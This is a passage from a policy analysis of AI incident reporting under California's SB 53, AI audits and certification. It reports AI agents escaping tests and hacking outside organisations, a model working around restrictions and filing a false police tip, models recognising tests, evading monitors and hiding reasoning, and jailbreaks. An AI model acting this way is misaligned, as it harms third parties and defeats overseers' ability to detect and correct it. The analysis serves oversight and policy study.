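SB 53 defines four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The table applies these definitions to the Hugging Face hack and to incidents Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites.

| Event that SB 53 covers | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Claude on real websites |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that "results in death or bodily injury" | No: no known injury | No: no known injury |
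| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No: the known harm was far too small | No: the known harm was far too small |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No: OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury | No: no known injury |
| A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to escape its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable, but the state said the hack fell below the threshold | Probably not: the known deception was aimed at an outsider |

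The second row depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. The Hugging Face hack met this second requirement because it was an unsupervised cyberattack by agents that had evaded control. But even if it had destroyed $100 million of property, that would have been only a tenth of the property damage threshold.

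The fourth row is the only one that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, and it comes closest to covering the hack. An agent that escapes a test and attacks a real company looks like good evidence of increased risk. But getting past a control doesn't always involve deceiving anyone, and the law exempts behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still hadn't told the public what it had asked the agents to do. Without knowing that, outsiders couldn't judge whether the exemption applied.

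Normally the developer makes this judgement, and nobody reviews it unless the event becomes public. In this case the state could give its own view only because OpenAI had already announced the hack. New York employers have much the same freedom to decide whether the city's hiring law covers their software.

### How the OpenAI hack came out

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face fairly quickly, in the same month it occurred. But it didn't notice the attack while it was happening, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the agents had been breaking out for months before the attack.

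The full extent took even longer to emerge. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models. In some cases the models had bypassed an organisation's security or might have disrupted an online service. OpenAI's agents had also got into government websites in Australia and the United States. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that outside researchers identified further incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents.

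Other US disclosure laws would have helped only in particular circumstances. Publicly traded companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notices when certain kinds of personal data are exposed. But Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming behaviour it discovers in testing if the behaviour hasn't led to a data breach, affected investors or caused some other concrete harm.

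Voluntary disclosure still had consequences. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced new security measures. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and testing. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law.

OpenAI's proposed definition of an incident would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would be a big improvement on a threshold of 50 casualties, and the Hugging Face hack would probably qualify. The proposal's extension to models in training may matter less than it seems, because SB 53's incident form must already include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The current requirement for injury or enormous damage is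 a more obvious obstacle to reporting.

State officials also began to investigate. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, after several states wrote to OpenAI asking for transparency. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has been investigating as well.

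A subpoena can uncover facts that a developer would leave out of a short incident report. Bonta also has powers outside SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, notes that OpenAI made binding security commitments to Bonta when it restructured in 2025. Bonta is also watching whether AI companies comply with state laws on consumer protection, privacy and data security. These older laws and the separate agreement may do more to hold OpenAI to account than SB 53, which was written for frontier AI.

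### Claude and the false police tip

Anthropic disclosed less dramatic behaviour. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, the company reported that Claude had acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

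In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and other news reports.

SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the fourth kind of incident covers a model that deceives its own developer, whereas this tip could have deceived the police. A small model may also have been trained with too little computing power to count as a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold.

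OpenAI's proposed amendment wouldn't cover the false tip either, since sending a message through a public web form doesn't breach anyone's security or expose a secret. Yet a false murder tip could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The tip is also evidence of how a model behaves when nobody is watching closely, and a regulator would want to know if the same thing happened at several companies.

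Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had also disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta reported a similar breakout. SB 53 did not force the three developers to disclose these events. They deserve credit for doing so, but a less candid developer could have had a similar incident and kept quiet. By the end of September, Bonta was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026), but OpenAI was the company that received California's subpoena. Developers that see a candid rival investigated may decide it is safer not to disclose their own incidents.

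### A promise that outsiders could check

SB 53's published frameworks have been more useful to outsiders than its incident reports. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI's framework, published in May, committed the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The documents it published with those models contained no risk tiers for any of the four dangers.

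OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the newer models under an older set of rules, its Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. It placed Astra in the highest category for cybersecurity risk under those rules. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older rules didn't include an assessment of loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face hack had just illustrated.

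No court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law. If it committed three violations, the penalties would total at most $3 million. Still, anyone could compare the framework with the later documents and see that the tiers were missing. SB 53 had made a company's description of its own safety practices something close to a legal standard, and an intermediary used it without needing access to the company's records.

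The same method can't show whether a published risk tier is correct. If OpenAI had placed Astra in the lowest tier for loss of control, The Midas Project would have found a tier published where it expected one, and could have disputed it only with evidence from testing. A company can also make its framework easier to follow by promising less, though it must publish and explain any important change within 30 days.

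California has not announced any penalty under SB 53. It is too early to conclude that the state never will, because enforcement began less than a year ago, and especially because Bonta's investigation continues.

### What employees can report

Employees may know about an incident long before outsiders do. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the Act or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

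These protections have some force. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees can also report a danger before it does any damage. An employee who saw AI agents breaking into other companies might reasonably have believed that the agents could cause a catastrophe, and so could have been protected in reporting a hack that the company itself didn't have to report.

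The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version also protected contractors. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people covered and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer in another department who found evidence of a breakout would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations and so may not help if the breakout was dangerous but legal.

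SB 53's list of protected recipients also doesn't include independent safety evaluators, although they may be better able than a state official to understand what an employee tells them. Duball describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with such evaluators. One of the three said they had been OpenAI's contact with Redwood Research and METR, two outside organisations involved in reviewing the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

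Investigators can also frighten potential whistleblowers by accident. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, one of the 16 requests in Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI is for the names of everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The names could lead investigators to good witnesses. But an employee who expects the company to put their name on a list for the government may decide not to raise a concern in writing.

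### How California dealt with Cruise

California had far more control over driverless taxis. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Cruise told regulators about the crash but not about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said company representatives had shown it video only up to the car's first stop. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to show officials the whole video, at times over a bad internet connection, and had relied on it to reveal the dragging instead of mentioning it themselves. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration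 (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and asked Cruise for the full video, which it received on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars in California, saying that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless operations across the country two days later and recalled 950 cars in November to change their software.

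This meets the test for oversight because officials found out what the car had done, judged it unsafe and took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads about three weeks after the crash. But the report alone would have misled them. They caught the omission because they could get the video and had another source of information.

Losing its permit to carry passengers in San Francisco did Cruise much more damage than the financial penalties. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report, and $112,500 to the California commission that regulates taxi services. These penalties total about $2.1 million, little more than the maximum for two violations of SB 53. Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

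Crash-reporting rules also have a much lower threshold than SB 53. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, with the shortest deadlines for the most serious ones. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report, within ten days, any collision that causes property damage, injury or death, and it publishes the reports. A scraped bumper can be enough to require a report, whereas under SB 53 an incident that hurts nobody must cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

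Small crashes can reveal a fault before it injures anyone. In 2024, NHTSA began investigating Waymo, Cruise's main rival, after reports that its cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles or had seemed to break traffic laws. Waymo updated its software, and in 2025 it formally recalled more than 1,200 cars because they could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. A series of such reports lets a regulator see a pattern where a single collision might look like bad luck. The false police tip could be part of a similar pattern in AI models, but nobody is collecting the reports that would show it.

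Road crashes are easier to notice than AI misbehaviour because they happen in public, often with a witness or a damaged vehicle, and the police may arrive within minutes. An AI agent can break into a server without anybody seeing it, and the best record of what it did may be on its developer's computers. Access to the developer's records is therefore even more important than access to Cruise's video was.

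A developer also doesn't need California's permission to train or release a model, so the state has no permit to suspend. Bonta can demand evidence from OpenAI, as the DMV did from Cruise, but SB 53 doesn't let him stop OpenAI from operating its models if the company gives a misleading answer.

### New York, Illinois, Europe and Washington

New York and Illinois have followed California's example. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute, a conservative think tank, thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus among state bills on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

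New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee frontier developers and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These provisions take effect in January 2027. A specialist office could become better at judging reports than an emergency agency with many other jobs. But a shorter deadline doesn't help with events that the developer never discovers or that fall outside the definition of an incident.

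The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track these incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can involve a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, major disruption to critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines, including five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

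The Hugging Face hack looks much more like a reportable event under these European rules, although it is less clear how they apply to an experimental model that isn't yet on sale in the EU. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model and require a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, which is the closest current AI law comes to the DMV's power over Cruise. There is little evidence yet of how well the system works, because the Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old and the incident reports it receives are not public. A separate reporting duty covers high-risk AI systems, but most of the rules for those systems are still postponed.

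The US federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. In early October 2026, OpenAI and other leading developers began implementing a non-binding safety framework they had agreed with the White House. According to Duball, it commits them to stronger internal oversight and independent audits. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who reportedly circulated an early version, called the framework "a start".

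If the companies open their models to good auditors, the agreement could reveal more than SB 53 does. But the agreement is non-binding, so nobody can fine a company for breaking it, and companies could lose interest once the publicity fades. The federal government has no general system for collecting reports of dangerous AI behaviour. A bill introduced in Congress would require developers to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, even before it causes harm.

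Under SB 53, OES can accept compliance with federal rules or guidance instead of its own reporting rules, but only if the federal standards for reporting incidents are about as strict as California's or stricter.

### Evidence now, rules later

The best defence of SB 53 is that it was only meant to be a beginning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they regulate AI too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that governments can use to check the companies' claims and write better laws.

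This argument has considerable merit. Legislators in 2025 would have struggled to write sensible technical rules for agents that didn't exist yet. Because of the frameworks, the Midas Project already has a written promise to compare with OpenAI's conduct, and the summaries of internal risks may be giving officials information that the public can't see. The first annual report on incidents isn't due until 2027. Ziosi and colleagues also accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

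But the most important evidence of 2026 didn't come from SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers supplied it, and they could have done so without the law. The "verify" half also looks weak beside the "trust" half. The state can receive a company's summary of its internal risk assessment, but SB 53 gives officials no routine way to examine the tests behind it. (Two of the report's authors have since moved to Anthropic and to OES, which gives them useful experience but also makes them less than neutral judges of the arrangement.)

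SB 53 also has the kind of specification gap that Shen and colleagues at Stanford found in California's training-data law. SB 53's stated purposes include alerting the government to emerging risks, but under its definition, a risk mostly counts as an incident only after it has led to injury or disaster. Outsiders also can't verify a risk assessment that a developer both conducts and summarises.

Newsom's administration has moved towards a similar view. In September 2026, the governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them and refers to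 dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

The recommendations would shift rule-setting to the state, which would write baseline safety standards for AI companies. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, report more kinds of incident, and prove that they could shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Two laws that Newsom had recently signed, SB 813 and AB 1405, would help supply the independent assessors.

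These proposals would fill most of the gaps that the Hugging Face hack exposed. Independent testers might find dangerous behaviour that a company had missed, officials could judge it against a common standard, and a shutdown order would be a much stronger consequence than a $1 million fine. But the proposals are only recommendations, and only the legislature can change SB 53. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will have to decide whether to support them.

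A power to shut down a model also depends on someone noticing the problem in time. The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits while its cars were still on the road because a crash had alerted it. OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false police tip. An order to shut down either model would have come too late to prevent the incident, though it might have prevented later ones.

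## Can audits and certification find what disclosure misses?

An auditor can choose what to test, demand records and contradict the company, while someone reading a disclosure sees only what the company chose to include.

Hardly any single user could tell the two invented chatbots apart, though the first answers 1 in 500 health questions dangerously and the second 1 in 2,000. An auditor who put 20,000 questions to each would expect about 40 dangerous answers from the first and 10 from the second, a difference far too big to be luck. The auditor could also try questions the developer hadn't thought of, such as ones from people with poor English. If the first chatbot's developer had published a rate of 1 in 2,000, the auditor would have the evidence to dispute it.

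People audited software long before modern AI. In the 1980s, American Airlines extended its flight-booking program to other airlines, and an audit found that it put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. A travel agent looking at one screen would have had trouble spotting the pattern. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, the airline's president defended the ranking to Congress as the competitive reason for building the system.

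An auditor can detect bad behaviour and judge it against a standard, but somebody else usually has to impose the consequences, so an audit alone is not oversight.

### What an auditor can see

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the company hands over. The table uses a medical chatbot as an example.

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the chatbot answers the auditor's questions dangerously | Problems the questions miss, and any model the company hasn't released |
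| Internal documents and records | Whether the company already knew, how many users complained, and whether it ran the tests it described | Anything nobody at the company recorded |
| Model internals | Possible signs that the model treats a test differently from real use, and what it can do without its safeguards | Anything that current methods can't interpret |

Querying an AI product costs little, and a company can't easily keep an auditor from using a product that anyone can buy. But queries wouldn't have helped with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because outsiders couldn't use those agents. An auditor with access to OpenAI's logs might have found the earlier breakouts.

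In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, lists four things an overseer can examine: a model's internal computations, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task, its actions, and its communication with other AI systems. An ordinary customer sees some of the actions and perhaps some of the reasoning.

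In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law that would give outside evaluators much more than that. They would get the developer's most capable models, an unredacted copy of its latest risk report, and reasonable answers to their questions. They would then publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the report's main claims and whether the developer had good reasons for what it cut from the public version. Under California's SB 53, the public cannot check whether a developer cut more from its published reports than the law allows.

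### Who picks and pays the auditor

The best evidence that audits can change behaviour comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required yearly audits of highly polluting plants. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and sent the results to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, as companies do in most audits around the world.

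The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

In practice, the regulator considered the reports useless. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably making up readings. When independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same plants, they found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put the plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

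The researchers randomly assigned about half of the experiment's 473 plants to a new system. Each of these plants was given a randomly chosen auditor, whom a central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy: the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

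Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit, which cut the rate from 29% to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the drop at 28%. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They also had the most to fear from honest readings, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and could order a plant's electricity cut off. Better audits might have achieved little if the regulator had been unable to punish anyone.

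Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose. And if plants can pick a different auditor next year, an auditor still has a reason to be lenient, even when expecting repeat readings. Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software to prevent auditors and officials from influencing the assignments.

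Pollution is easier to audit than AI. Each pollutant has a legal limit, and two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings at the same chimney. No law sets a maximum rate of dangerous medical answers from an AI model, and a second auditor might use different questions or test a newer version of the model. But the main lesson from pollution audits also applies to AI. An auditor whose income depends on the company has a reason to report what the company wants.

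### What developers changed after outside tests

In 2018, an early AI audit called Gender Shades used queries alone to test how well software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could tell whether a face in a photograph was male or female. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) checked what the companies had done since. All three had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The follow-up also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

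This suggests that a company responds when an audit names it, and that rivals don't necessarily look for the same fault in their own products. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. The first audit didn't measure Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, which gave the three named companies a known target.

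Governments now test many of the most advanced models, sometimes before release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. AISI works with developers on these safeguards, so it may deserve some of the credit for the improvement. But developers also had their own reasons to improve them, and there was no comparison group of untested models.

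In September 2025, OpenAI reported that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that a jailbreak found by government testers had led it to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

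In both cases, the developer invited the testers in, decided how much to show them and chose to act on their findings. It also had an obvious interest in keeping attackers out. A developer might respond more slowly to a finding that its chatbot flatters people, since customers may like it.

Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By 1 October it had tightened control of internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, and it was resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

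### Who certifies AI in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a "conformity assessment" before it goes on the market. The assessment covers areas including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security. The developer then signs a declaration that the system complies and gives it the CE mark, which is also used on other products such as toys and kettles.

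In most cases, the developer assesses its own system.

| Type of system | Who carries out the assessment | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Software for decisions about hiring, education, credit or welfare | The developer | December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as some kinds of facial recognition | The developer, if it fully follows official EU standards; otherwise an outside body | December 2027 |
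| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the existing product law requires, often an outside body | August 2028 |

A company that sells software that screens job applicants will be able to certify it without an outside review. Regulators can ask for the paperwork later and take action if the system breaks the rules. New York City's hiring law has loopholes, but it does require an independent auditor.

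Self-assessment is quick, the developer knows the system best, and Europe doesn't have enough qualified assessors to examine every piece of hiring software. It can also force a careless company to run tests it would otherwise have skipped. But a developer that misunderstands its own system, or wants to hide a fault, may pass itself anyway.

The outside assessors are "notified bodies", organisations that a national government has approved for the job. Most are private companies. The developer normally picks one and pays its fees, as plants in Gujarat did with their auditors before the experiment.

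Most of the audit and certification system isn't operating yet. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready, so nobody can say how well AI conformity assessments work. The rules also wouldn't require them for ordinary general-purpose chatbots. The chatbot that told a user to stop taking epilepsy medication would need an assessment only if its developer had intended it for a high-risk purpose such as medical treatment.

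### How certifiers have missed serious problems

Europe already certifies medical devices in much the same way, and that system failed badly with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified PIP's quality system and visited its factory repeatedly over about a decade. PIP was secretly filling implants with cheap industrial silicone, and it could hide the evidence because it knew when the inspectors were coming.

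French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received them. TÜV Rheinland had mostly been checking PIP's procedures and documents. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a company's business records, though they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU has since required unannounced visits at least once every five years for many devices.

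An assessor who read an AI developer's safety procedures but never tested the model could make the same mistake. Even if the procedures were excellent, the model might give dangerous advice.

Certification can even attract untrustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites displaying a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had more to gain from a seal than honest, well-known ones did, and TRUSTe's standards were loose enough to let them in. TRUSTe also earned its income from the sites it certified. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission said the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

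Edelman found no such problem with the Better Business Bureau's seal, which was harder to get. So voluntary certification doesn't have to mislead, but a lenient certifier can end up certifying the companies that most need oversight.

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX went wrong for a different reason. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. The 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

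A US House committee that investigated the 737 MAX crashes concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had conflicts of interest. The FAA had also come to rely on Boeing for the knowledge it needed to judge Boeing's work. Regulators of frontier AI could easily come to rely on developers in the same way, because few people outside those companies have trained a frontier model.

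Volkswagen's diesel cars passed accurate laboratory emissions tests by behaving differently when they were tested. Their software detected an official test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers noticed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and US regulators made the cheating public in 2015.

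### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently in a test even if nobody programmed it to cheat. AISI reported in May 2026 that frontier models were increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A medical chatbot might be more careful with a neatly written exam question than with a hurried message from a real user. An auditor could then find 1 dangerous answer in every 2,000 while the public received 1 in every 500.

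An auditor could examine how the model behaves in real use, much as a car can be tested on an ordinary road. The auditor could review a random sample of real conversations, with names and other personal details removed, or write test questions that resemble them as closely as possible. Either method requires access to the developer's records. Researchers also build scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave while it seems to be unobserved, but the experts AISI interviewed disagreed about how informative the results are.

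Another approach is to look for signs of trouble in the model's reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, output and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Typically, one model reads another's written reasoning and actions and tries to stop it before it does damage.

Monitoring AI systems is getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solved difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, and had become better at controlling what their written reasoning revealed when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*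 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

These results come from tests, and in some of them the testers told the model to evade its monitor, so they don't show that models are hiding things from auditors in ordinary use. But they mean an auditor who can read everything a model writes may learn less from it than they would have a year ago. AISI doesn't think other methods, such as studying a model's internal computations, can fully replace readable reasoning yet.

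Models can also cheat on tests. AISI describes a cybersecurity task that its staff had set up wrongly, so it was impossible to solve. A model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating, but treats the monitor's count as a minimum because it may miss cases. An auditor who doesn't notice the cheating could credit a model with an ability it doesn't have, or overlook how far it will go to finish a task.

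Even a perfect audit can quickly become outdated. If an audit takes six weeks and the developer updates its model every month, customers will already be using a different version by the time the report comes out. The company that deploys the model can also change the model's behaviour by giving it new instructions or tools.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but a developer can avoid this for some changes by describing them in advance. A notified body's certificate for a biometric system can last up to four years, with periodic audits of the developer's quality procedures during that time. Repeating a smaller set of tests after every major update would probably catch more problems than a single thorough assessment before release.

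### California's registered auditors

AB 1405 and SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, are meant to create a profession of AI auditors, but neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor.

AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may do certain audits of whether a company's controls meet state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must give the company a signed report and turn down work if a financial or personal interest could be expected to affect their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

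SB 813 creates a higher tier, called independent verification organisations, for auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify for this status and how they can lose it. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

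That condition prevents an obvious kind of bribe, but it doesn't stop a company from hiring a more lenient organisation next time. California's rules look more like Gujarat's before the experiment than like the ones that worked. They include registration, a ban on conflicts of interest and the threat of removal, but they don't assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund or require anyone to repeat a sample of their tests. The agency could add some checks when it writes the detailed criteria.

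Legislators also weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer later could still have a reason to go easy on it.

SB 813 went through bigger changes. It began as a plan for private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer sued over an injury could have used its certificate to create a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. This would have given companies strong reasons both to get certified and to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators replaced the plan with a state commission on AI safety standards, then dropped the commission too (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence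 but doesn't have to accept it as proof.

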